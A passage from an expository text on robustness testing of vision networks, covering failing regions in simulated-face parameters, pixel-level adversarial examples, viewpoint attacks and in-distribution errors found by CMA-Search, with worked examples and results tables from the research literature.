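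A search should be most valuable when failures are rare. Random draws work well against the SE-CBAM network because it fails to match more than 2 per cent of Gaussian faces. If it failed on only one face in 100,000, about one in 500 sets of 200 random draws would include a failure. A search could still make progress, because it can follow a fall in similarity from 0.7 to 0.5 long before any pair fails. Corso and colleagues make the same case for guided search in general. The MobileNet results fit this reasoning, since MobileNet had the fewest random failures and was the only network on which the search did better than 200 Gaussian draws would.

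Each success also gives a developer a specific face with known settings, which they can render again, alter one parameter at a time, or add to the training data. Ruiz, Bellver and colleagues trained a network on examples found this way in their study of body measurement. Their search mostly found bodies with a very high body mass index, which were very rare in the training data. To keep the shapes realistic, they started each search from the measured shape of a real person and limited the number of steps. They trained the network on the resulting silhouettes and then on real ones.

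Training with the simulated bodies found by the search made the network's measurements of real people up to 10 per cent more accurate than training with no simulated bodies or with randomly chosen ones. A silhouette has no skin, shadows or facial detail, so the simulated and real images were much more alike than rendered faces and photographs are. Even so, the improvement over random bodies suggests that the search found shapes the network needed to learn.

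## Regions of failure compared with single adversarial examples

Each run of the search stops at the first face the network fails to match. That face could be surrounded by faces that match correctly, or it could be one of many similar faces that all fail. Ruiz and colleagues expected failures to form connected regions of simulator parameters, and wrote an algorithm that starts from one failing face and maps the region around it. They hoped that users could then use a model only within its "regions of reliability", where its answers tend to be correct.

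### Spreading out from one failing face

The algorithm is a version of flood fill, which drawing programs use for the paint-bucket tool. Colour spreads from the clicked pixel to the pixels touching it, and stops at an outline. Ruiz and colleagues apply this method to a grid of simulator parameters centred on the failing face. With n parameters, each grid point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down along each axis.

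1. Put the neighbours of the failing face on a list.
2. Take a point off the list, render its pair of images and compute their similarity.
3. If the similarity is below the match threshold, add the point to the region and put its untested neighbours on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The invented similarities below show how this works with one shape and one texture parameter, both in standard deviations. The match threshold is 0.298.

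| Texture | Shape 0 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1.0 | Shape 1.5 | Shape 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| −1.0 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Suppose the search has found the face at shape 1.5 and texture 0, which scores 0.28. Two of its four neighbours pass, with 0.35 on the left and 0.32 above. The other two fail, with 0.25 on the right and 0.29 below, so the algorithm tests their neighbours as well. Two neighbours of the face at shape 2.0 also fail, with 0.29 above it and 0.27 below it. Every remaining neighbour passes, so the search stops. The region has five points, and the algorithm tested 11 of the 25 on the grid, counting the starting face.

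It never reached the failing face in the top left corner, which scores 0.27, because faces that pass lie in between. A tester would find that face only if another run of the search happened to end there.

### One failing region among four networks

Ruiz and colleagues tried the algorithm with the first shape parameter and the first texture parameter. Each image pair consisted of a frontal view with a neutral expression and a full profile with the jaw open. They also tested a full grid of both parameters and plotted the similarity as a surface, known as a loss landscape. A failing region is an area where the surface falls below the threshold.

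Of the four networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested, only the base model had a region of failure. The other three matched every pair on the grid, and MobileNet's surface was far above the threshold and had a completely different shape. All four trained on the same photographs and have similar LFW scores. The researchers have no confirmed explanation for the different surfaces, and some of the variation could be due to chance in training.

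A surface over two parameters also covers only a very small part of the simulator's range. The SE-CBAM network has no failing region in this part, yet the search over 62 parameters succeeded against it more often than against the base model. A tester who saw only this surface would have wrongly ranked the SE-CBAM network as more robust than the base model.

The size of a region also depends on the threshold. In the invented grid, raising the threshold from 0.298 to 0.335 enlarges the region from five points to nine. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false matches therefore also enlarges the regions of false non-matches.

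Ruiz and colleagues conclude that simulated failures belong to connected regions. One region in one network is little evidence for this, but a weaker form of the claim is almost certainly true. If a tiny change in a simulator setting causes only a tiny change in similarity, then any face that scores clearly below the threshold has at least a small patch of failing faces around it. The size of the patch matters, but Ruiz and colleagues plot their region without reporting how much of the range it covers.

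### What a grid costs and what it misses

A grid with ten values on each of 62 axes has 10⁶² points. Flood fill tests only the failing region and its border, but even these can contain too many points to test. A region just two points wide along every axis has 2⁶² points, about 4.6 quintillion. Testing them at a thousand pairs a second would take almost 150 million years.

Ruiz and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation for regions that look safe. The tester restricts the search to such a region and runs it many times. If few runs find a failure, the region may be reliable. However, the search often gets stuck before it reaches a failure, so finding few failures doesn't prove that the region is reliable.

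Another option is to test a few scenarios and predict the results of the rest. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot. The method tests 10 scenarios, chooses 20 more to test, and fits a model that predicts which scenarios the robot will fail. Running 30 tests is practical, but the results for most scenarios are only predictions.

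Even a complete grid can't show for certain whether the model fails on the faces between its points. In the invented example, two neighbouring failures at shape 2.0 are half a standard deviation apart and score 0.25 and 0.27. For a face between them to reach 0.298, the similarity would have to rise by 0.048 from one side and 0.028 from the other, a total of 0.076 over 0.5 standard deviations. If the similarity never changes faster than 0.15 per standard deviation, every face between them fails. But the tester can't assume this limit, because elsewhere in the same table the similarity changes by 0.09 in one step, a rate of 0.18. Ruiz and colleagues also warn that small steps in the parameters can change the loss sharply.

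A mathematical proof can establish that every point in a region fools the network, including points that were never tested. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an algorithm that produces regions of more than 10¹⁰⁰ points with this guarantee. It works for changes in pixel brightness and for geometric changes to an image. For a simulated face, the proof would also have to account for how the renderer turns the simulator's parameters into pixels.

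### Changing pixels and changing a scene

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, write the two kinds of attack as nearly identical problems. In the usual kind, an attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that changes the answer of a network F:

minimise the size of δ, such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

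In the other kind, θ is a list of scene features, such as an object's position or the camera angle, and a renderer R turns it into an image. The attacker looks for the smallest change π to the scene:

minimise the size of π, such that F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

The mathematics barely changes, but the results mean different things to a tester.

| | Pixel-level adversarial example | Simulated adversarial face |
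|---|---|---|
| Space searched | Colour values of an image, often over 100,000 | Simulator parameters, at most 62 in these experiments |
| Name for the change | None, since it looks like faint noise | Long nose, tucked-in jaw, turned head |
| Could arise without an attacker | Hardly ever | Yes, if real people have that combination of features |
| Neighbours also fail | Often | Yes, in the one region that Ruiz and colleagues mapped |

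When a failure is described by named features, such as a tucked-in jaw, a developer can look for photographs of people who have them, which isn't possible with a particular pattern of noise. However, named features make distances harder to define. Jain and colleagues point out that no single measure obviously suits features of such different kinds. For example, one degree of yaw has no natural equivalent in skin tone.

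Simulated failures can also be unrealistic, since the search can produce faces that nobody has. An experiment on a simpler problem suggests that restricting a search to plausible images should remove many strange errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task in which they knew the exact boundary between classes. With unrestricted changes, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they allowed only images that the task could produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent. The remaining errors tended to lie close to the true boundary, where people would also find the answer difficult. The simulated pairs with tucked-in jaws may be errors of this sort.

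### Pixel-level examples form regions too

Pixel-level adversarial images form connected regions, as simulated failures do. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested the early suspicion that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search could reach. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for handwritten digits and one for photographs. Then they added random noise to each image 100 times and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label.

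The adversarial images usually kept their wrong labels when noise was added. Moving them completely out of the failing region took noise considerably stronger than the change that had created them. The regions around the original, correctly classified images were even more stable. For the photographs, the 100 noisy copies of an image tended either to all keep the label or to all lose it.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions lead from an image to a failure. They treated the loss as changing at a constant rate near the image, so that it rises fastest along its gradient. Suppose a change of the allowed size needs only a share α of the largest possible rise to cause an error. They proved that the number of directions at right angles to one another that each achieve this is

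k = 1/α², rounded down, up to the number of pixel values

If a fifth of the largest rise is enough, there are 25 such directions. On handwritten digits, one network had an average of 44, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, only about two of 15 directions also fooled the second network, though random combinations still did so 63 per cent of the time.

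Pixel-level failures are connected, extend in many directions and can be common to several networks. Ruiz and colleagues contrast their regions with the single points found by most earlier attacks. Those attacks do return single points, but the failures themselves lie in larger regions. The simulator's advantage is that people can interpret the axes of its regions. An airport couldn't use a failing region with 25 dimensions of pixel noise to decide how to set up its lights or cameras.

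### How the size of a region limits its distance

If a failing region contains even a small share of the randomly altered versions of an image, it must come surprisingly close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* using a flat boundary that separates correctly classified images from errors. They place the original image on the correct side, at distance d from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

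Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no matter how many pixels there are. A noisy copy is an error if this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so if the error rate is 1 per cent under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23.

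The noisy copies are much farther away, typically at a distance of σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so little of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can move straight there. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48.

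Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several behaved much as the formula predicts. In one example, a network labelled about 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A different attack found an error with another label at only 0.024. In their plot of a two-dimensional slice of the space, the errors from noise and from the poodle attack were in the same connected region.

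For error regions of any shape, if a share μ of images with Gaussian noise are errors, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The distance is greatest when the boundary of the error region is flat. Pixel-level adversarial examples are therefore less surprising than they seem, since any network that makes some mistakes on noisy images must have errors close to at least half of them.

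The same reasoning applies to simulator parameters, where the distance from the average head to the boundary of a failure region can be used to estimate how many people fall inside the region. If each coefficient follows a standard normal distribution and the boundary is flat, the share of people beyond it is Φ(−d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and d is the distance in standard deviations. That share is about one in 740 at a distance of 3 and one in 30,000 at 4.

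A face with 30 coefficients at 1.5 standard deviations is about 8.2 standard deviations from the average face, and almost no real faces are that far out. But the search does not minimize distance from the average, so the failing region may extend much closer to the average than the face it returns. A tester can check by moving the failing face back towards the average in small steps. If it still fails at 3 standard deviations, a region with a flat boundary would contain at least one person in 740, though one with a curved boundary could contain far fewer.

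Random tests are more likely to find a region of failure if it is large, while an attack can find even a small one if there is a path to its edge. Jain and colleagues turned rendered objects at random by up to 43 degrees, which reduced one classifier's accuracy from 98.6 to 58.2 per cent. Their best gradient-guided attack reduced it to 48.5 per cent, and an evenly spread sample of the same range reduced it further. Failures apparently filled much of this range, which favours random tests.

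### Growing a box of reliable settings

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a region by its edges instead of testing every point in it. Their method starts from one list of settings and grows a box around it. In one dimension, the box is an interval from a to b, and f(u) is the network's score for the correct label at setting u. The simplest version moves the upper edge in proportion to

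f(b) − λ(b − a)

The lower edge follows the same rule in the other direction. The penalty λ keeps the interval from growing forever. With λ = 0.1, a width of 3 and a score of 0.9 at the edge, 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the edge moves outwards. If the score drops to 0.2, the result is −0.1 and the edge moves back. In a better version, the tester also evaluates a slightly larger box and looks for high scores inside the boundary and low scores just outside it. To map a failing region instead, the tester replaces f with 1 − f.

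Each step tests only the corners of the box and of the larger box. In eight dimensions, each box has 256 corners, so a step takes 512 tests and 800 steps take about 400,000. By comparison, a grid with 180 values on each of the eight axes has 1.1 × 10¹⁸ points. But the face simulator has 62 parameters, so a single box has 2⁶² corners and the method becomes impractical, as flood fill does.

Hamdi and Ghanem applied the method to four well-known classifiers and 100 rendered objects, varying the direction and height of the camera. They report the average size of the reliable box as a share of the whole range.

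| Network | Reliable box (% of range) | Error on ordinary photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87 | 43.45 |
| VGG-11 | 9.72 | 30.98 |
| ResNet50 | 16.79 | 23.85 |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92 | 22.55 |

InceptionV3 makes the fewest errors on photographs but has the smallest boxes. Ruiz and colleagues likewise saw large differences in their four landscapes despite similar scores on photographs. The percentages don't measure the share of viewpoints that each network gets right, because the boxes grow from only four starting points and can't follow an irregular outline.

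A more serious weakness of testing only a box's corners is that it can miss failures inside the box. Using a grid of camera angles, Hamdi and Ghanem found what they call "semantic traps", regions where the network fails, surrounded by settings where it is confident. InceptionV3 was especially prone to them. The method would classify a box with four good corners and a trap in the middle as reliable.

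They also averaged the maps of different networks for the same kind of object. Some failing regions, such as certain views of a cup, appeared in several networks, which suggests that the shared training photographs lacked those views. By the same logic, the region that Ruiz and colleagues found in only one of their four networks probably results more from that network than from the training photographs.

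### Learning a spread of failing viewpoints

Later methods search for a whole distribution of failures. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for camera positions from which a classifier mislabels an object. They first trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs of an object to draw it from new viewpoints. Six parameters set the camera's rotation and position. The search then adjusts the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over these parameters to maximise

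average loss + λ × entropy

Entropy is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best solution would shrink to the single worst viewpoint. The term also pulls the mean away from the limits of the allowed range. This might have helped the face search, which tended to get stuck at those limits.

Dong and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 100 objects with different values of λ.

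| λ | Spread of yaw (standard deviation) | Sampled viewpoints that fail (%) | Central viewpoints that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6° | 92.0 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 21.6° | 88.8 | 98 |
| 1.0 | 23.9° | 77.0 | 92 |

With λ = 0.01, the distribution covers almost five times as much yaw, and its failure rate is only about three percentage points lower. The method tests samples from the distribution, so it identifies a region where failure is very likely but doesn't prove that every viewpoint in it fails.

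A wide zone helps with two practical problems. Nobody can place a real camera exactly at a computed position, so a failure has to persist despite small errors in placement. The neural renderer also makes mistakes, which might fool the classifier from one viewpoint but are unlikely to do so from many. When Dong and colleagues replaced the learned renderings with images of the original objects, 91 per cent of the central viewpoints still fooled the classifier with λ = 0.01, compared with 87 per cent with λ = 0.

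The researchers then filmed eight real objects from around the computed viewpoints. ResNet-50 mislabelled at least 81 of 100 video frames for each of seven objects, including a shoe and a toy-sized school bus. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame.

This argument for regions is weaker for simulated faces, because a large region of failures rules out rendering artefacts that appear only from some angles, but not differences from the real world that are present in every image. An artefact that appears from one angle will probably vanish from the next, but the face simulator leaves hair out of every rendering. If a network fails because a head has no hair, it may fail across a large region of simulated faces but not on any photograph.

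A single Gaussian also covers only one region. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) plots a classifier's loss over yaw and pitch and shows several separate failing regions for one object. It replaces the single Gaussian with a weighted mixture of Gaussians, each of which can cover a different region, and trains classifiers on viewpoints drawn from the mixture. Classifiers trained on the earlier method's single region had learned to resist that attack but did not become reliable from other viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), by the same team, adds a method that certifies a radius around a viewpoint within which the classifier's answer is reliable.

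### Using a region

Grouping failures into regions helps testers avoid overcounting them. A thousand neighbouring failures may all have the same cause, and reporting them separately would exaggerate what the test found. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which looks for rendered car interiors that a model describes wrongly, gives the example of scenes that differ only because a piece of luggage is turned slightly. It therefore measures how diverse the failures are as well as how many it finds.

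If a region of failure is defined by pose or lighting, an operator can set a rule to avoid it. At a border gate, for example, the operator can ask travellers to face the camera and retake any picture with too much yaw. This doesn't work for a region defined by head shape or skin tone, because travellers can't change their faces. The system will tend to reject people in that region, so the operator has to give them another way through or ask the developer for a better network.

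A region also makes it easier to find real images for comparison. Hardly any real face closely matches a simulated one on every parameter, but many may fall within a range of values on two of them. A tester could estimate the shape and skin parameters of existing photographs with software such as DECA, then compare the model's scores for people inside and outside the range. The people inside it would differ in all their other features, which the simulated region kept fixed. If the model still failed more often on them, the tester would have good evidence of a real weakness. If it didn't, the simulator might be wrong or the region might exist only for heads that are otherwise average.

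Finally, a region has a probability, which a single point doesn't. In the invented example, each of the five failing grid points can represent the square around it, half a standard deviation wide. If shape and texture follow independent normal distributions, about 4 per cent of people fall within the five squares. If one picture in 1,000 at a gate shows an open-mouthed profile, and this is unrelated to face shape, the failure would occur about four times in 100,000 pictures. This estimate assumes that the other parameters make no difference. Its normal distributions also come from the people whose scans went into the simulator, so an airport with a different mix of travellers would need its own figures.

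## Object recognition failures inside the training range

Many of the faces that Ruiz and colleagues found are unusual, so the networks may have failed because they had never trained on anything similar. If that is the whole explanation, a developer could fix the failures by collecting more varied photographs. This explanation is hard to test with a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, because nobody knows exactly which combinations of face, pose and light its photographs cover. Researchers can test it in object recognition by rendering both the training and test images, so that they know the range of every setting.

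### Familiar objects in strange poses

For an earlier experiment on networks trained on ordinary photographs, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (*Strike (with) a Pose*, 2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, mostly vehicles and street objects. Each belongs to a category in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Google's Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, recognised 83 per cent of upright views of these models, so it could usually recognise rendered objects.

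The team then placed each object in random poses, each set by three rotation angles and three position coordinates. They tested three million poses per object, a million under each of three lighting conditions. Inception-v3 labelled the median object correctly in 3.09 per cent of poses. Accuracy ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for an umbrella.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the range of poses. Objects could be upside down or far from the camera, and the correct answers were concentrated among objects close to it. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But small changes also caused errors. When they changed one angle at a time from poses that the network recognised, the smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees.

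The same study also tested whether other networks failed on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled, using 1,350 such poses per object. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 99.4 per cent. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67 per cent of random poses, so knowing that Inception-v3 had failed on a pose barely helped to predict whether AlexNet would.

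The results for YOLOv3 are more informative because it locates objects as well as naming them, and was trained on a different collection of photographs. For 13 of the objects, it recognised 81 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but only 24.5 per cent of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

### How much missing poses explain

Many of these poses were probably absent from the training photographs. Alcorn and colleagues compared a sample of failing poses with the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object, and even the closest matches looked mostly different.

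They also collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered similar objects in the same poses. When the photograph looked unlike ImageNet's usual pictures, the network mislabelled 98.3 per cent of the renderings too. For ordinary-looking photographs, it labelled about 45 per cent of the renderings correctly. Since it had mislabelled those ordinary-looking photographs, unusual poses can't explain all its errors.

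Later networks did better after training on more images. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects rotated around one axis at a time. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than on upright views. The best network, whose training included 300 million images, lost 14.5 points. This is consistent with the idea that small datasets lack many poses, although this network's training also included artificially rotated images.

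Some general-purpose models recognize rotated objects almost as well as people do. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and models choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent and people 98.9 per cent, while the best network trained only for vision scored 70.1 per cent.

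Alcorn and colleagues suggest two possible causes: training photographs may leave out uncommon poses, or networks may fail after slight changes to poses they were trained on. Both may contribute. To separate their effects, a tester needs a training set that includes every pose.

### Training and testing on the same range

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered a training set of about half a million images. It covered 11 kinds of object, with 40 models of each kind and 1,000 images of each model. Every object had the same plain material and the background never changed, so a network couldn't rely on colour or scenery.

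Ten numbers describe the camera: three each for its position, the point it is aimed at and its tilt, and one for its field of view. Each scene also has one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers that set its size, position, direction and colour. The team drew these settings from fixed uniform distributions. The camera could be on any side of the object and at any tilt, so upside-down views were as common as upright ones.

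The test images came from the same distributions as the training images, so a view that a network misclassifies here is not rare, unlike a face with 30 unusual features.

Still, a view that the network gets wrong may be inside the training range but far from any view of that object in the training set. A thousand points spread over ten camera settings are only as dense as a grid with two values for each setting.

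### How CMA-Search works

Madan and colleagues named their method CMA-Search after an existing algorithm, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy. CMA-Search starts with an image that the network labels correctly and looks nearby for one that it mislabels.

1. Take the camera settings of the starting image as the mean of a normal distribution.
2. Draw a group of candidate settings from the distribution and render them.
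3. If the network mislabels any of the images, stop and return that one.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and move the mean towards those with the lowest probability.
5. Stretch the distribution in the directions where those candidates lie, and return to step 2.

A search over a scene stops after 15 rounds if it has found nothing. To search the lighting, the tester keeps the camera fixed and varies the lights in the same way.

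Suppose the search varies two camera coordinates and starts at (0, 0), and the two best candidates are (1, 1) and (2, 2). If they count equally, the new mean is (1.5, 1.5). Both candidates lie on the same diagonal, so the next group of candidates will spread out more along it. The face search by Ruiz and colleagues also moves its mean but keeps the same spread in every direction.

Like the face search, CMA-Search doesn't need to calculate gradients through the renderer. Madan and colleagues tried using such gradients and found few errors. Alcorn and colleagues also had limited success with them when searching for poses that produced a chosen wrong label. They reached that label in 32 per cent of attempts with a differentiable renderer, compared with 92 per cent when they estimated the gradients by changing each setting slightly. The two methods used different renderers, so the comparison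 is only approximate.

Madan and colleagues say that constraints keep the candidates inside the training range. Their published algorithm doesn't include a step that enforces this, so it doesn't show how the method handles a candidate outside that range.

### Errors near correctly labelled images

The table shows how often CMA-Search found an error and how much it had to move the camera or change the lights. Accuracy is measured on new images of object models the network had trained on. The last three networks are transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks above them.

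| Network | Accuracy (%) | Camera search succeeds (%) | Average camera move (%) | Light search succeeds (%) | Average light change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
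| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to handle objects that move sideways in the picture. The camera search succeeded less often against them than against ResNet18, but it still succeeded about half the time.

The networks weren't very accurate even on random test images. ResNet18 mislabels a quarter of them, so many of the images it labels correctly are probably similar to ones it gets wrong. The least accurate networks were also the easiest to fool with the camera search, and the most accurate was the hardest. A comparison with random camera moves of the same size would show how much the search contributes. A face recognition network at a border gate makes far fewer errors on ordinary pictures, so these results don't show how often a similar search would fool it.

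A camera move of 1.83 per cent can change the view a lot when the camera is close to the object. Madan and colleagues give moves as a percentage of the range of the camera settings, so if each position coordinate runs from −8 to 8, the average move was about 0.3 units. A sideways move of that size changes the viewing angle by about 2 degrees from 8 units away, but by about 30 degrees from half a unit away, the closest the camera can be.

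The errors on random test images showed no clear pattern in camera position, direction, tilt or field of view. That would make it hard for an operator to avoid them with a simple rule, such as keeping the camera level.

The team also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates a slightly different view from a single picture. They found errors in both ResNet18 and CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. They excluded blurry views and acknowledge that the generated images are only approximately within the training distribution. The later published version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), extends the findings to Co3D, a collection filmed by people walking around everyday objects.

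Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on Co3D without searching for the worst views. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. Views from an ordinary walk around an object are therefore much easier to recognize than the worst views found by a search.

### Errors in an easy problem

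Madan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with networks that were over 99 per cent accurate. Each data point was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for the "low" class and all between 20 and 40 for the "high" class. Any one number is enough to tell the two classes apart.

Researchers trained networks to classify lists of 20, 100 or 500 numbers, then started CMA-Search from 1,000 correctly classified lists. Until the training sets became very large, the search found an error inside the training range from almost every starting point. Increasing the length of the lists from 20 to 100 multiplied the training data needed for a robust network by almost 100. With 500 numbers, even ten million training examples weren't enough to make a network robust.

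Some of these errors may not have been very close to the starting points. The search could run for 1,500 rounds here, and the team gives no maximum distance. As the training set grew, the average distance to an error increased, until the nearest errors were outside the training range.

A network can make errors inside the training range that a random test almost never finds. Suppose each point is a list of 100 numbers, and the network adds 60 of them, subtracts the other 40, and answers "high" if the result is above 300. Low points score 0 on average and high points score 600, both with a standard deviation of about 58. The network gets a random point wrong only if its score is more than five standard deviations from its class average, which happens about once in ten million draws.

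A low point can have 4 for all 60 added numbers and −4 for all 40 subtracted numbers. Its score is then 400, so the network classifies it as high, although every number is well inside the low range. A search can find this point by moving each number a little in the direction that raises the score.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar fault in a network trained to tell which of two nested spheres in 500-dimensional space a point lay on. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But most of its 500 coefficients were outside the limits required for perfect accuracy, so it must have misclassified some points on the spheres. On typical points, the wrong coefficients compensated for one another. With 50 million training points, the same kind of network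 learned a perfect solution.

### Two explanations

Madan and colleagues think these errors occur because, in a high-dimensional space, most points are close to the true boundary of their class. A finite training set contains too few examples near that boundary to locate it exactly. The network learns a smooth boundary in slightly the wrong place, and a search finds the misclassified points between the learned boundary and the true one.

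The rival explanation is that the network has learned an irregular function, with spikes where its output suddenly changes. If so, errors would be scattered throughout the training range, and better regularisation, which penalises unnecessarily complicated functions during training, should remove them.

The team compared the explanations by plotting two-dimensional slices through correct points and nearby errors. The slices showed an area of correct answers, then a continuous band of errors, then points outside the class's range, with no scattered spikes. The team concluded that the true boundary caused the errors and that better regularisation wouldn't help.

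The slices are good evidence against spikes, but not against using regularisation. The invented rule has no spikes either, and a slice through one of its errors would show the same continuous band. Its boundary is tilted because some of its weights have the wrong sign. Adding all 100 numbers with equal weight would separate the classes perfectly, and a penalty on large weights tends to spread the weight evenly.

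The effect of random starting weights also suggests that training matters. The team retrained a robust network for lists of 20 numbers, changing one thing at a time. The search succeeded from 8 per cent of starting points when the training data was new, and from 99 per cent when the starting weights were new. Random differences in starting weights could also help explain why the four face networks have different loss landscapes.

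The team couldn't draw comparable slices for rendered objects because the true boundary between categories such as car and bus is hard to define. The rendered images show that errors exist inside the training range, but they don't show which explanation is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

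### Training on the errors

Adding errors to the training data didn't help in the simple experiment. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of them to 100,000 ordinary points, each a list of 100 numbers, and the search still found errors from every starting point. They say this only made the training set slightly larger. Their robust network for lists of 20 numbers had trained on 100,000 points, and lists of 100 numbers need almost 100 times as much data, so 120,000 points was probably far too few.

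In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made images of letters from 1,000 fonts with known shifts, sizes and rotations, and searched those settings for images that networks misclassified. Training on these images made networks more accurate on ordinary test images. Stutz et al. regard such errors as ordinary mistakes on new data, which become less common as the training set grows.

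Training a network on its failures can improve its performance only on the objects used in that training. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of their 30 objects, and its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects from the same categories, the error rate was still 89.2 per cent. The network may have relied on the plain grey background or on details of the 30 objects. A developer who trains a face network on simulated failures should therefore test it on heads that weren't in the training data.

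### What carries over to faces

The object experiments make it plausible that a face network also fails on some faces and poses within its training range. More photographs of unusual people might not fix those failures.

The explanation based on true boundaries is harder to apply to face verification networks, which have to compare people they have never seen before, than to object classifiers, which have a fixed list of categories. Turning the head in a same-person pair never brings the pair closer to a true boundary, because the right answer stays the same. In practice, the match threshold is the boundary that matters.

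The cause of the failures that Ruiz and colleagues found is unclear, because either unusual features or the domain gap could have put the faces outside the training range.

A better test would use a network trained only on rendered faces, such as the one Kortylewski and colleagues trained on a million of them. A tester could search the same ranges of shape, skin, pose and light that produced the training images. Any failures would then be inside the training range, with no domain gap between training and testing. If the search found few failures, those of networks trained on photographs would more likely be due to faces missing from their training data or to the domain gap.

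## Test faces made by editing images in a generative model

A rendered head without hair may cause errors that no photograph would. A tester can narrow this domain gap by using StyleGAN, a generative model trained on photographs of faces. It generates faces of people who don't exist but could pass for real, and these look much more like photographs than FLAME renderings do. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, edited StyleGAN faces and searched for versions that a recognition network identifies as someone else. However, nobody can be sure an edited face still shows the same person.

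### Moving a face through latent space

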